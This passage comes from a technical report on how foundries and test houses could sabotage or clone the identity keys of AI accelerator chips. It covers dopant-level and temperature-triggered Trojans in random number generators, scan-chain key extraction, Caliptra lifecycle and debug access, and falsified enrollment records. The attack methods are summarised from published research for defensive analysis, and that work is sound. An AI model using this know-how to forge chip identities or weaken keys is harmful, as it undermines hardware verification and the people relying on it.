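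The software found every added cell, which is encouraging because a leaking Trojan would most likely need added logic. The three misses were all replaced cells at 28 nanometres. Puschner and colleagues attribute them to image quality and expect a better microscope and better software to help. Even if the software misses half of the replaced cells, a Trojan that replaced ten would escape detection only about once in a thousand times, provided the misses were independent. Escape would be more likely if the misses had a common cause, such as a cell type that photographs badly.

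It is less clear whether the method would work on an AI accelerator. An H100 die measures about 800 square millimetres. At the pace achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would need around 30,000 hours, or more than three years, to image all of it. It would actually take longer, because TSMC makes the H100 in a much finer process and smaller features need sharper images. A larger chip would also produce more false alarms, about 245,000 for a billion cells at the 28-nanometre chip's rate.

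An inspector who only wants to check the chip's identity circuitry can image a much smaller area. CHIPS Alliance expects Caliptra to occupy less than one square millimetre of a large chip, about the area that Puschner and colleagues imaged in a day and a half at 28 nanometres. A Trojan that reads or replaces the key has to connect to something in or near that block. But the connection might be only a wire in a higher layer, which images of the lowest layer would not show. The inspector also needs the layout file to compare with the images, so an outside inspectorate would need help from the designer or the foundry.

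Imaging destroys the chip, so no chip that goes into service has been imaged. If the foundry altered its only set of masks, every chip has the same Trojan, and imaging one good specimen is enough. But a foundry that paid for a second set could print the Trojan on selected wafers only. If 1% of the chips came from those wafers, an inspector who destroyed 20 chips picked at random would have an 18% chance of including an altered one, and would have to destroy about 300 for a 95% chance.

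## Could a foundry weaken the random numbers that keys are made from?

When a chip generates its own UDS seed, the seed's secrecy depends on the chip's random number generator rather than on the tester or the HSM. A foundry that weakens the generator can try the few seeds that remain possible until it finds the one that produces chip 4471's public key. It therefore doesn't need an accomplice to collect the secret from each chip, as it would with the key-leaking Trojan in the previous section.

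In the best-known demonstration, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) sabotaged a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Their paper, *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, is an extended version of a 2013 conference paper.

### Two registers in Intel's generator

The generator has two main parts, an entropy source and a fixed algorithm. The entropy source is a small unstable circuit that settles unpredictably on 0 or 1. The algorithm takes these bits as its starting values and produces random-looking numbers much faster than the source could. It adds no randomness of its own, so an attacker who knows the algorithm and its starting values can produce every output, as Intel (2025) explains in its guide for programmers.

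The algorithm keeps its state in two 128-bit registers, *K* and *c*. To make an output *r*, it adds 1 to *c* and encrypts the result with the AES cipher, using *K* as the encryption key:

*r* = AES<sub>*K*</sub>(*c* + 1)

Two more encryptions then change *K* and *c* for the next output. The generator also mixes fresh bits from the entropy source into both registers, which is called reseeding. It reseeds after every output when demand is low, and after at most 512 outputs when demand is high. Someone who knows neither register has a 1 in 2<sup>128</sup> chance of guessing *r*.

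Becker and colleagues fix all 128 bits of *K* and all but *n* bits of *c*. The output can then take only 2<sup>*n*</sup> values, and the foundry can list them because it chose the fixed bits.

### Changing the dopant

Each bit of a register is stored in a small circuit called a flip-flop. The foundry can make the bit stick at 1 or 0 by changing the dopant in some of the flip-flop's transistors. Dopants are impurities that make a region of silicon either n-type, which conducts through electrons, or p-type, which conducts through positive charges. If the foundry uses the wrong type in certain regions, one transistor becomes a permanent connection to the supply voltage and another loses its connection to ground. The flip-flop then outputs 1 regardless of the value the generator sends it. The opposite change makes it always output 0.

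In the cell library that Becker and colleagues used, this requires altering 4 of a flip-flop's 32 transistors. The other 28 still switch, so the flip-flop's power consumption stays similar. With *n* = 32, the foundry fixes 224 bits by altering 896 transistors, in a chip that may have 80 billion.

The foundry adds no transistors or wires, so filling the empty space in a layout does not prevent the change. The metal and transistor gates also keep their shapes, so an inspector looking for added or replaced cells would see nothing wrong. Becker and colleagues consider the change practical for a factory because a commercial technique for hiding circuits from people who might copy them already uses different dopants in a very similar way.

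### Passing the tests

With *n* = 32, the sabotaged generator passed every test in the statistical suite published by NIST, the American standards institute. AES turns even similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated, so the numbers look random to anyone who doesn't know the fixed bits. *Improved Approaches to Online Health Testing in SP800-90 RNGs* (Johnston 2015), a talk by an Intel engineer, makes the more general point that nobody can test for randomness itself. A health test inside the chip can only look for signs of a broken source, such as far too many ones. In this attack the source works properly, and the sabotage is in the circuitry that processes its output.

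Intel's design also tests itself each time the chip powers up. The self-test replaces the entropy source with a known stream of bits, computes a 32-bit checksum of four outputs and compares it with a stored value. A careless choice of fixed bits would give the wrong checksum, but the foundry can work out the test input and the correct checksum from the design, then search for fixed bits that give the same checksum. Becker and colleagues estimate that this search takes about 2 billion simulated attempts, which a modern computer can easily run. The self-test still catches ordinary defects, so its failure rate raises no suspicion.

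Becker and colleagues did this work in layout files and simulations, with an open 45-nanometre cell library. They didn't manufacture the altered generator or find one in a shipped processor. In their 2013 conference slides, they suggest the main practical obstacle is probably learning the design and the test procedure. That obstacle is lower for a foundry that makes an open design such as Caliptra.

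### From one output to a 512-bit seed

Suppose 4471 made its identity key from a single 128-bit output of a generator sabotaged with *n* = 32. The key would be one of 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, possible keys. A server that tested 100,000 guesses a second could try them all in about 12 hours. Every chip from the same masks has the same fixed bits, so the foundry could do the search once, store the list of public keys and look up each new chip's public key in it.

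A Caliptra seed is harder to guess because it has 512 bits, as many as four outputs. If the generator reseeds after each output, each of the four has its own *n* unknown bits, and the whole seed has 4*n*. With *n* = 32 that makes 128 bits, far too many to search. The foundry can't guess the four outputs one at a time either, since it has only the public key to check against, and that depends on all four. (If the generator made the four outputs without reseeding, the last three would follow from the first, and the seed would again have only 32 unknown bits.)

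The foundry would therefore have to choose a smaller *n*, which would make the generator repeat itself sooner. The table assumes a generator that works like Intel's, four separately reseeded outputs, and one server testing 100,000 seeds a second. The last column shows how many outputs a tester would have to collect to have a better-than-even chance of finding two that match.

| Random bits left in each output (*n*) | Unknown bits in the seed (4*n*) | Time to try every seed | Outputs until a repeat is likely |
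|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 128 | about 10<sup>26</sup> years | about 77,000 |
| 16 | 64 | about 6 million years | about 300 |
| 10 | 40 | 127 days | 38 |
| 8 | 32 | 12 hours | 20 |

A hundred servers would cut the 127 days for *n* = 10 to about 30 hours, so a foundry might settle for *n* = 10. But the generator would then have only 1,024 different 128-bit outputs, 16 kilobytes in all, and a million-bit sample taken for a statistical test would contain each one seven or eight times. A sound generator would practically never repeat a 128-bit output.

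Even the version with *n* = 32 is easier to detect than its test results suggest. A tester who collected 77,000 of its 128-bit outputs, about 1.2 megabytes, and searched them for duplicates would probably find a pair. They would need access to the generator's direct output and a reason to look for repeats.

Repeats would also appear among finished chips. With 40 unknown bits in the seed, two chips would probably share a public key once the factory had made 1.2 million. With 32 bits, about 77,000 chips would be enough. A CA that compared the public keys in its certificate requests would notice the duplicates.

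### A generator that fails when hot

A foundry could avoid most of these repeats by weakening the generator only while the chip makes its seed. *Temperature-Based Hardware Trojan For Ring-Oscillator-Based TRNGs* (Ghandali, Holcomb and Paar, 2019) describes a Trojan that switches on at high temperature. Like the dopant Trojan, it adds no gates.

Ghandali and colleagues altered a random number generator that sends three signals round a ring of gates at the same time. Electrical noise changes the distances between the signals until two collide, and the time this takes supplies the random bits. They changed the voltages at which one gate's transistors switch, so that heat slows this gate more than the others. The slower gate makes one signal start late, so two signals collide almost at once, after a nearly constant time. The altered generator passed all the reported NIST tests at 25 and 60 °C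 but failed four of the seven at 120 °C. An evaluation laboratory would discover these failures only if it tested the generator at that temperature.

An attacker who knew the pattern would have an 85% chance of guessing a 128-bit key made at 120 °C within 2<sup>25</sup> attempts, which would take under six minutes at 100,000 attempts a second. A 96% chance of guessing a 256-bit key required 2<sup>55</sup> attempts, or more than 11,000 years at the same speed. The paper gives no figure for 512 bits, but a Caliptra seed would presumably be too hard to guess unless the attacker made the output more regular.

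The chip also has to be hot when the seed is made. The factory normally makes the seed during testing, so the foundry would need to control the test floor, have an accomplice there, or rely on a test that already runs hot. Burn-in runs hot, but none of the published flows creates the identity during that step.

### ROCA

In 2017, researchers found weak keys in millions of certified security chips made by the German company Infineon. The flaw, known as ROCA, was in the software library that generated the chips' RSA keys, and it was apparently a mistake. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can find the primes can compute the private key. Nemec, Sýs and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that the library built its primes in a way that lost much of their randomness. Even a perfect random number generator would not have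 helped, because the fault was in how the library turned random numbers into keys.

Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. According to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017), breaking a 2,048-bit key on a thousand rented machines would take at most 17 days and cost at most $40,300. A 1,024-bit key would take at most 45 minutes and cost at most $76. The average cost would be half the maximum. The affected products listed on the discoverers' page, CRoCS's *ROCA*, include chips used for trusted boot, which checks a computer's software as it starts.

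An ordinary laptop could recognise the weak RSA keys in microseconds by a pattern in the public key alone, so owners could check their devices quickly. A saboteur would avoid such a pattern, and an outsider could see none in the public keys from a dopant Trojan, apart from any duplicates. An attacker had to break each ROCA key separately, whereas one search of a sabotaged generator covers every chip from the same masks. ROCA shows that weak keys can pass certification and reach tens of millions of devices, though it doesn't threaten Caliptra's keys, which are not RSA keys.

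### Adding a second source

A designer can combine the generator's output with numbers from another source using XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. The result is unpredictable as long as one of the numbers is unpredictable and independent of the other. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips that stop working without a valid licence, suggests XORing several sources to protect the random numbers in its licence requests.

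The chip has to mix its random sources after the last part that the foundry might have sabotaged. Extra sources that feed into Intel's registers would not stop the dopant Trojan, because the fixed bits would stay fixed. *Surreptitiously Tampering with Computer Chips* (Schneier, 2013) quotes the Linux developer Theodore Ts'o, who was glad to have resisted pressure from Intel engineers to rely on Intel's generator alone. But a reader's comment under the post describes how a malicious processor could still defeat the mixing. If the processor can read the other random data before it supplies its own number, it can compute a number that cancels the rest.

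A foundry that can sabotage one source of randomness on the chip can probably sabotage two, so the second source should be off the chip. The factory's hardware security module (HSM) could supply the second random value, and the tester that delivers it to the chip would handle only one of the two values needed to compute the key. Caliptra also lets the buyer add randomness after delivery.

Another option is to derive Caliptra's obfuscation key from a PUF, so that a foundry that guessed the seed would still lack a secret, but the foundry makes the PUF too. *TroPUF* (2026) tested Trojans in several PUF designs. About half of the response bits normally differ from one chip to another, but only about 1% did once the Trojans were active. They also made each chip's own responses unstable. A chip can't rebuild its key from unstable responses, so these particular Trojans would be better at breaking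 identities than at cloning them.

### Looking for the change

Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, showed that dopant changes can be seen with an electron microscope. They first polished a test chip down to its contacts, the small metal plugs that touch the silicon. The microscope's beam charges the contacts, and how quickly the charge drains away depends on the dopant underneath. All four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon showed up as different shades.

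The method needs up to 16 times as many images as imaging a metal layer does. By the estimate in Sugawara's slides, an AES circuit of about 15,000 gates would take 77 images at the lower magnification, so it might need about 1,200 at the higher one. That is manageable for a single random number generator. But the test chip was made on a 180-nanometre process, and nobody in this exchange tried the method on transistors as small as an AI accelerator's.

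Covering a whole accelerator would be harder. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, expect good dopant images of an entire die to be costly and difficult to obtain. They also re-examined Puschner and colleagues' published images and, in all four processes, found cells with different functions that looked the same from the back. An inverter, for example, could pass for a buffer, which leaves its signal unchanged. Puschner and colleagues had suggested that poorer images and more complex cell libraries caused their misses at 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues trace the problem largely to the cell libraries and advise designers to avoid the lookalikes in sensitive circuits.

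A better self-test would be cheaper and would cover every chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) proposes choosing the test input only after the foundry has made the chip. The buyer or a trusted company would then program that input and its matching checksum into the chip. The foundry could no longer pick fixed bits to suit the test, and bits chosen without knowing the input would pass only about once in 4.3 billion times. In a second version, a remote server sends new input for every test. A foundry could still tamper with the test circuit, although a test that never reported a defect would look suspicious.

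Intel's design doesn't let testers read *K* and *c* directly, which would be the simplest way to find bits that never change. As Becker and colleagues note, Intel left ordinary test ports out of the generator because they could undermine its security. A thief could use the same port that reveals stuck bits to read the numbers that become keys.

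## Can scan chains and debug ports expose keys during testing?

Intel left scan chains out of its random number generator, although chip designers put them nearly everywhere else. A large processor keeps its working values in millions of flip-flops. In test mode, extra wiring links the flip-flops into long chains, and each flip-flop passes its bit to the next. A tester shifts a chosen pattern into a chain, lets the chip run for one clock cycle and shifts the result out. If a gate between two flip-flops is faulty, some bits of the result will be wrong.

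Without scan chains, a tester could only set the chip's input pins and watch its outputs. A defect deep inside might take thousands of cycles to affect an output, or might never affect one during the test, so the factory would ship more faulty chips. Designers can also connect the chains to the chip's five-pin JTAG test port so engineers can look for faults after the chip is on a board.

A scan chain that lets a tester read every flip-flop also lets the tester read any keys stored there. Someone who can load values into the chip may also be able to switch off its memory firewall or encryption, according to *Scan design and secure chip*.

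### Recovering a key from a cipher's registers

The first published scan attack was on DES, an older cipher that mixes data with a key in 16 rounds. Yang, Wu and Karri (2004), in *Scan Based Side Channel Attack on Dedicated Hardware Implementations*, simulated a DES chip and worked out which positions in the scan chain belonged to the cipher's registers. They then found the first-round key with three chosen inputs.

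Recovering an AES key took more inputs, as *Secure Scan* (2005) by Yang, Wu and Karri showed. With a 128-bit key, AES scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and its strength depends on all ten. A typical circuit runs one round per clock cycle and stores the result in a register. An attacker who stops the chip after the first round and shifts out the register's contents has only one round to undo.

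The registers that held the key weren't on the scan chain in this attack. Yang and colleagues compared inputs that differed in a single bit and counted how many bits of the result changed. Some counts could come from only one pair of values inside the cipher, which reveals one byte of the key. The attack needed 544 inputs on average, most of them to find the 16 key bytes at about 32 inputs each. Guessing the key without scan access would mean searching 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities.

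Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker who didn't know the order of the scan chain. A test house may know more, since the order helps it diagnose faults. But they attacked an AES circuit on its own, and in an accelerator many other circuits would share the chains. They expected this to make the attack harder but still feasible. Researchers later extended scan attacks to RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, and to chips that compress their test output. Caliptra decrypts its UDS seed and computes its identity key at every start, so its registers also hold intermediate results that an attacker would want.

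### Keeping secrets off the chains

Leaving the registers that hold keys out of the scan chains is not enough by itself, because the AES attack worked without those registers. CHIPS Alliance tells designers to leave out both keys built into Caliptra's circuits, the obfuscation key and the key for the CSR checksum. Its *Caliptra Subsystem Integration Specification* (2025) recommends the same for the hash of the Raw Unlock Token.

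Caliptra therefore also clears its secrets before scanning starts. The rest of the chip has to warn Caliptra and then wait 5,000 clock cycles, which is 12.5 microseconds at Caliptra's top speed of 400 MHz. The accelerator's designer has to build the circuitry that enforces this wait. CHIPS Alliance requires a report from the design software to show that the obfuscation key is off the scan chains, but for the wait, as for most of its security requirements, it asks only for a statement of conformance. An outside inspectorate would have to trust that statement or examine the design.

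Yang and colleagues proposed a different arrangement, in which the cipher uses a copy register during testing instead of the real key. The tester can fill this register with any value, so it can check the cipher thoroughly by trying many keys. When the chip switches to secure mode, the register loads the real key and scanning is disabled until the power is turned off. They saw problems with two simpler ideas. Disconnecting the scan chains after the factory test prevents fault-finding in the field, and an attacker can work out a scrambled chain order by statistical analysis.

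### What each Caliptra state opens

At the time of the DES attack, Design & Reuse's *Scan design called portal for hackers* quoted one specialist who expected lifecycle control to resolve the conflict by blocking test features while secrets are in use. Caliptra's lifecycle controller works on this principle. The table combines the access rules in CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide and its *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025). The "chip-level port" is a JTAG connection to the whole accelerator, and the designer decides what it reaches.

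| State | Debug access | Scan access | UDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, TestLocked | Lifecycle controller only | None | Not yet written |
| TestUnlocked | Caliptra, its control processor and the chip-level port | Caliptra and the rest of the chip | Not yet written |
| Manuf | Lifecycle controller and chip-level port | None | Written in this state |
| Manuf, after debug unlock | As in TestUnlocked | Rest of the chip, if the designer allows it | Working copy cleared |
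| Prod, ProdEnd | Lifecycle controller only | None | In use |
| Prod, after debug unlock | Depends on the level granted | Rest of the chip, if the designer allows it | Working copy cleared |
| RMA (returned chips) | As in TestUnlocked | Caliptra and the rest of the chip | Working copy cleared |
| Scrap | Lifecycle controller only | None | Meant to be erased |

To prevent scan attacks, the factory is meant to write the unique device secret (UDS) only after the chip leaves the open test states. In the TestUnlocked state, a tester can shift out the contents of Caliptra's own registers, but the chip has no UDS to expose yet. When the chip enters the Manuf state, Caliptra's scan access closes, and the factory then burns the UDS seed into the fuses. The chip can't go back to TestUnlocked afterwards.

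CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide lists no way to unlock debugging in the ProdEnd state, but its hardware specification allows the same unlock as in Prod. The specification also bars a chip in ProdEnd from ever entering RMA.

### Between the seed and Prod

In 4471, a secret and a debug path can both be present on the chip from when the seed goes into the fuses until the chip enters Prod. During that time the chip restarts, outputs its CSR and, if the factory follows the guide's order, waits for the HSM to sign the certificate. The chip-level port is open throughout. Caliptra's core stays closed to debuggers, so the main danger is what the designer has connected to the port elsewhere on the chip.

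The fuse memory has its own test interface, which manufacturers use for early checks and repairs. CHIPS Alliance requires designers to limit this interface to a few predefined test locations and to shut off the memory's debug access by the time the chip enters Prod. Its separate rule against debug paths that read fuses applies to the production state and doesn't mention Manuf. If a designer left such a path open during Manuf, a tester could read 4471's encrypted seed. The tester couldn't decrypt it alone, but a foundry that had read a shared obfuscation key from the masks could help the tester compute 4471's identity key and clone the chip on an ordinary computer.

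While the chip is in Manuf, a tester can also ask to debug Caliptra itself. The tester sets a pin before the chip starts, and the hardware immediately wipes the working copy of the UDS. The chip then hashes the tester's password and compares the result with a value in the fuses. A correct password opens the ports to Caliptra's core and its control processor, and can open scan access to the rest of the chip but not to Caliptra. The fuses keep the seed, so the chip regains its identity after a normal restart.

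CHIPS Alliance chose a simple password for this stage because an authorised company's factory handles the chip. That reasoning fails if the forger works in the factory. Wiping the UDS first protects it from a dishonest tester who knows the password, but only if the foundry built the wiping circuit as designed.

Getting access in Prod takes more than a password. The chip sends its identifier and a 48-byte random number, and whoever requests access must sign both with two private keys, one for each of Caliptra's signature schemes. The fuses hold hashes of up to eight pairs of public keys, one pair for each level of access. Each signature covers one chip's identifier, so a signature that unlocks chip 4471 won't unlock another chip. However, someone who stole the private keys could sign for any chip that accepts them. Here too, the hardware wipes the UDS before it opens any port.

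In its review of Caliptra, the security company NCC Group (2023) also set out to check that certificates a chip makes while under debug do not lead back to the identity the vendor signed. If this safeguard works, an attacker who opens a chip for debugging can't use the session to sign valid attestations as that chip.

### Chips that come back

When a customer returns a faulty accelerator, engineers may need the same access they had at wafer sort. The RMA (return material authorisation) state reopens scanning of the whole chip, including Caliptra. To move the chip from the Prod state to RMA, an engineer needs its RMA token and physical access to hold a particular pin high. The company that ran the early tests may still have a copy of the token.

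In RMA, Caliptra's core enters debug mode and clears the UDS from its registers. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes a related precaution, in which OpenTitan erases the owner's data from flash memory and confirms the erasure before allowing the change to RMA. But clearing Caliptra's registers doesn't erase the seed in the fuses. Erasing the seed requires burning all its bits to 1, and the procedure CHIPS Alliance describes for this also requires a physical pin.

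A returned 4471 could therefore reach a repair laboratory with its seed still in the fuses and its test access about to be reopened. The CHIPS Alliance rule on fuse-reading paths doesn't mention RMA either. It would be safest to erase the seed before unlocking the chip and to revoke its certificate, though the chip would permanently lose its identity. A chip in ProdEnd avoids this risk, but the maker can't use full test access to investigate the fault.

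### CWE-1297

The hardware industry recognises this exposure as a standard design weakness. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, and three Intel engineers submitted an entry about test houses in 2020. That entry, *CWE-1297*, covers products that don't adequately protect confidential information on the device from outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs). Chips reach these companies before production is complete, when many debug and test modes are still accessible.

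Chipmakers often rely on non-disclosure agreements with outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs). MITRE's entry says these may fail because an OSAT has many customers and could share information by accident, its computer systems could be insecure, or an employee could be malicious. In its example, a chip's memory contains a key that unlocks every chip of the same generation, and the OSAT accidentally leaks the key.

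Caliptra's Raw Unlock Token also opens every new chip of a design, but it works only before a chip has a UDS. The tokens for later states are in each chip's fuses, and the designer can make them different for every chip. Separate tokens would follow MITRE's advice that an unlock request should open one part, not the whole product line. MITRE also advises chipmakers to remove all secrets from a chip's memory before sending it to an OSAT, and rates its measures as moderately effective. A chipmaker can remove all secrets before wafer sort, but not when it pays the OSAT to write the UDS at final test.

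### Debug ports in shipped products

The clearest documented case is an old one from satellite television, where receivers used a secret called a Boxkey to decrypt the broadcaster's signal. According to Yang and colleagues, hackers could read the Boxkeys of several types of receiver straight from the JTAG port, and people with a hacked key watched channels they hadn't paid for. The hackers didn't need to analyse any cipher because they could read the key directly.

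More recent attacks on security hardware have mostly used other methods. MITRE's *TID-214*, part of a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, cites research on attacks against AMD processors, Siemens industrial controllers and Cisco network equipment, and doesn't attribute any of them to an open debug port. In the AMD attack, researchers disturbed the processor's supply voltage to extract a secret unique to that chip, then used it to derive the keys that protected its stored data. A unique device secret (UDS) is the same kind of secret, so closing the debug port removes the easiest way to reach it but leaves harder ones.

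### Testing a generator without scan

Intel kept scan chains out of its random number generator because an attacker could use them to read *K* and *c* and predict its numbers, or to overwrite those values and choose the numbers. Intel relies on the built-in self-test instead. Yang and colleagues describe self-test in general as more secure than scan, but it needs more circuitry and detects fewer faults.

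In Intel's case, the undetected faults could include deliberate ones, such as the dopant Trojan, which a foundry can tune to pass the self-test. A scan chain would expose the Trojan because each stuck flip-flop would pass on the same bit whatever it received. The first test pattern would come out wrong, and the tester would reject the chip.

A designer with a lifecycle like Caliptra's could combine the two methods by scanning the generator in TestUnlocked and closing the chain before the chip makes its seed. The foundry would then need a Trojan that lets test patterns through and interferes only in normal operation. However, the chain stays in the silicon, so an attacker who reopened it could read the generator's registers.

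## What can a test house do with test programs, fuse writers and enrollment records?

A dishonest test house can cheat without using a scan chain or a debug port. It routinely runs the test program, a script that controls which tests the tester performs, which fuses it writes and what it logs. The tester runs whatever script the operator loads, and the designer learns about each chip mainly from the log. How far the operator could falsify a chip's identity depends on whether its secret comes from outside the chip, from the chip's own random number generator, or from physical variations in its silicon.

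### A secret from outside the chip

If the secret reaches the tester unencrypted, the operator can save a copy and later clone 4471. They can also write a secret they chose, so that the CA certifies a key they already know, or write 4471's secret into a second chip. Rambus, which sells technology for protecting keys in factories, overgeneralizes when it says that chipmakers currently provision keys unencrypted on contract manufacturers' test equipment. NVIDIA has documented an encrypted method for Tegra, its family of chips for cars, robots and other embedded computers.

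NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key Provisioning* describes a process much like the one in the patent by Huang and colleagues. Every Tegra chip of a given model has the same 64 secret keys in its internal read-only memory (ROM). NVIDIA has set aside 46 of these keys for companies that build Tegra chips into their products (OEMs), and assigns one to each. At a secure site, the OEM uses an HSM to encrypt and sign a package containing the fuse values and a small program that burns them. The factory sends this package to the chip over USB. The chip decrypts it with its own copy of the key and runs the program.

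The test operator handles only ciphertext and cannot read or change the secrets without the key. The fuse values can include a 256-bit "endorsement key", which is probably the closest thing in Tegra's fuse list to a device identity key.

The process gives less protection against duplicates. NVIDIA's example command to prepare a package names the chip model but no serial number, so an operator could apparently send one package to two chips and give both the same secrets. NVIDIA lets OEMs customise the process, and a careful OEM could prepare a separate package for each chip and compare the public keys afterwards.

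Someone could also read the keys by restarting the chip after the program had burned them but before it had burned the final lock. NVIDIA therefore provides a "hide bit", a fuse that the program should burn before the keys. After the next restart, any attempt to read the keys returns only ones. The hide bit doesn't take effect until then so that the program can check that it burned the keys correctly. But the program burns fuses in the order the OEM lists them and doesn't check that order, so if an OEM put the hide bit last, someone could still read the keys by restarting the chip before the hide bit was burned.

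### Who else might know NVIDIA's shared key?

NVIDIA generates the keys and keeps them in its own HSM. A key custodian at NVIDIA contacts the OEM to transfer a key, for instance by phone, and reads out the fingerprint of the OEM's certificate. NVIDIA's HSM then encrypts the assigned key so that only the OEM can decrypt it, and the custodian emails it. NVIDIA expects the OEM to import the key into an HSM, but NVIDIA's signing tool works with an HSM only if the OEM builds the connection or runs the tool on the HSM server. The tool also accepts the key as an ordinary file, so an OEM could leave it on an office computer.

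The foundry could read all 64 keys from the masks. For the newer Jetson Thor and Orin computers, NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key and Expansion Key Provisioning* states that the shared key is in the chip's RTL, the code the designer turns into circuits. The foundry also receives those circuits.

An outsider might also extract the keys from a chip bought in a shop. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) reports that researchers briefly disturbed the supply voltage of a Tegra X2 and read out its entire boot ROM and keys from its fuses. The researchers concluded from several sources, including an NVIDIA patent and a published header file, that the X2 has the factory provisioning feature and that the feature's keys are in this ROM, where nobody can change them after production. They don't report using the provisioning keys. NVIDIA confirmed the vulnerability and told them that later generations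 have protections against such attacks. The X2 dates from 2016, and NVIDIA's provisioning guide mainly covers its successor, Xavier, so this result doesn't prove that anyone can extract Xavier's keys.

A leak of a shared key would also expose old packages. A test operator who had saved every package for five years and then obtained the OEM's key could decrypt the secrets of all the chips those packages went into.

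OpenTitan avoids this problem by having each chip generate a fresh key pair for the transfer. The chip sends out the public key, and the HSM uses it to encrypt the device's secrets and certificate. A saved copy of the transfer can't be decrypted without the private key, which only that chip ever had. The chip accepts the transfer only if it came from a sender listed in its signed factory software.

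The HSM must verify that the public key came from a chip. If an operator could send a public key from a laptop instead, the HSM would encrypt a new secret and a matching certificate for the laptop, giving the operator a complete identity without a chip. OpenTitan guards against this with a tag, a checksum that the chip computes over its public key and serial number using an authentication key it shares with the HSM.

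### A key made on the chip

When chip 4471 generates its own secret and exports only the public key, the tester has no secret to copy. The operator can still replace the public key with one generated on a laptop. OpenTitan prevents this with an authentication tag, and Caliptra does so with a keyed checksum on the certificate request.

These tags are secure only if the keys that produce them stay secret. Caliptra's checksum key is in the chip's layout, so to get it, a test house would need help from the foundry or from someone who has taken a chip apart. OpenTitan gives the chip its key during manufacturing. OpenTitan's *Provisioning System* describes how the tester at wafer sort requests a 256-bit "wafer authentication secret" from a provisioning server and passes it to the die. At final test, the chip signs its certificate data with a key derived from this secret, and the server checks the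 signature before it certifies the chip's keys.

A final-test operator who never saw the wafer secret can't produce that signature. The wafer-sort operator might be able to, because the secret passed through its tester and OpenTitan mentions no encryption on the way to the die. If the wafer-sort operator kept a copy and gave it to the final-test operator, the two could enroll a laptop's key as a new chip. OpenTitan therefore has to assume that the foundry and the OSAT don't collude. A company that performs both wafer sort and final test could do this alone.

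A dishonest operator could also try to replace the secret a chip would generate for itself with one the operator has chosen. If a Caliptra chip accepts a UDS seed from outside, the operator could write the chosen seed into chip 4471 and let it request its certificate as usual. The request would have a correct checksum and would not reveal where the seed came from. The designer could prevent this by building the chip to accept only its own random numbers.

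### An identity read from physical variation

A PUF derives a secret from the chip's physical fingerprint, so the factory doesn't have to write one. Farahmandi (2022), in *Secure Heterogenous Integration*, compares a chip's ECID to a username and its fingerprint to a password. If the chip turns that fingerprint into a key pair and exports only the public key, the operator can do no more with that pair than with any other generated on the chip.

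Other designs export the PUF's responses so that a registry can recognise the chip later. The test house may see these responses as they go into the registry. It can't build a second chip with the same variations, but if the verifier only checks responses against the registry, a computer that replays the recorded ones will pass.

*Secure provisioning of secret keys during integrated circuit manufacturing* (Gotze, Iovino and Li, 2017), an Intel patent, describes a way to encrypt this exchange. The chip derives a key from its PUF and sends it out encrypted under another key embedded in the chip. The factory then encrypts the secret meant for the fuses under the PUF key and sends it back. The operator sees only ciphertext, but anyone who knows the embedded key can recover the PUF key and then the secret. If every chip of the design has the same embedded key, the scheme has much the same weakness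 as NVIDIA's shared keys.

CITADEL, the design in *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks*, aims to stop a test house from reading a chip's ID during registration and using it to register a counterfeit. The chip derives a 256-bit ID from its PUF responses and encrypts it with a key from an HSM before sending it to the registry, so an operator who intercepts the message learns nothing useful.

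CITADEL's rule against registering a chip twice would not stop a counterfeit from being registered before the genuine chip. The registry would then reject the genuine chip, and the operator could avoid questions by reporting it as scrap.

### False entries in the records

The designer normally expects some dies to fail. University of Florida's *Hardware Metering* (2018), a set of lecture slides, says that the foundry decides or predicts the yield (the share of dies that work) and communicates little with the design's owner.

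Suppose 4471 comes from a lot of 1,000 dies, of which 700 work. A test house that reports 680 keeps 20 good dies. Even if dies failed independently, chance alone would typically move the count by about 14, so 680 doesn't look suspicious. Over 100 lots the test house would keep 2,000 dies, while chance would typically move the total by only about 145. The designer could easily see that difference if it knew the true yield, but it learns the yield from the same test reports, so steady theft looks like a slightly worse manufacturing process. The designer could demand the failed dies back, count them and retest a sample.

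A die that the test house scraps at wafer sort may not have a secret yet, in which case a thief would still need to get a certificate for it. Dies can also be scrapped after certification, as can happen in Intel's flow, when they already have certificates.

A die that really is broken may be useless for training AI models but still able to sign a challenge. The identity block is a tiny part of a large accelerator, so a random defect is far more likely to damage something else. An operator could report this broken die as good and a working die as scrap. The yield would look normal, and the number of certificates would match the number of chips shipped. The buyer would receive a broken accelerator, so it would have to be an accomplice. It could show the broken chip's identity to an inspector and run the working chip elsewhere.

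*Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (Al Shaikh, Monjil and colleagues, 2022) discusses a related case, in which an untrusted foundry, or a rogue employee at a trusted one, ships a defective chip without permission. The paper proposes tracing such problems by analysing data from every stage of a chip's life. This analysis could expose a chip whose wafer-sort results don't fit its later behaviour, unless the same company falsified both sets of data.

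The operator can also enroll a chip that doesn't exist by generating a key pair on a laptop and adding the public key to the list as if a die had produced it. If the designer checks serial numbers against wafer maps, the operator must give the false entry the position of a real die that has no other entry, such as a scrapped die. In Intel's flow, such an entry could be enough if the test house controls the key that signs the list. Caliptra and OpenTitan would also require a correct checksum or signature from the supposed chip.

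### Letting the designer decide which chips pass

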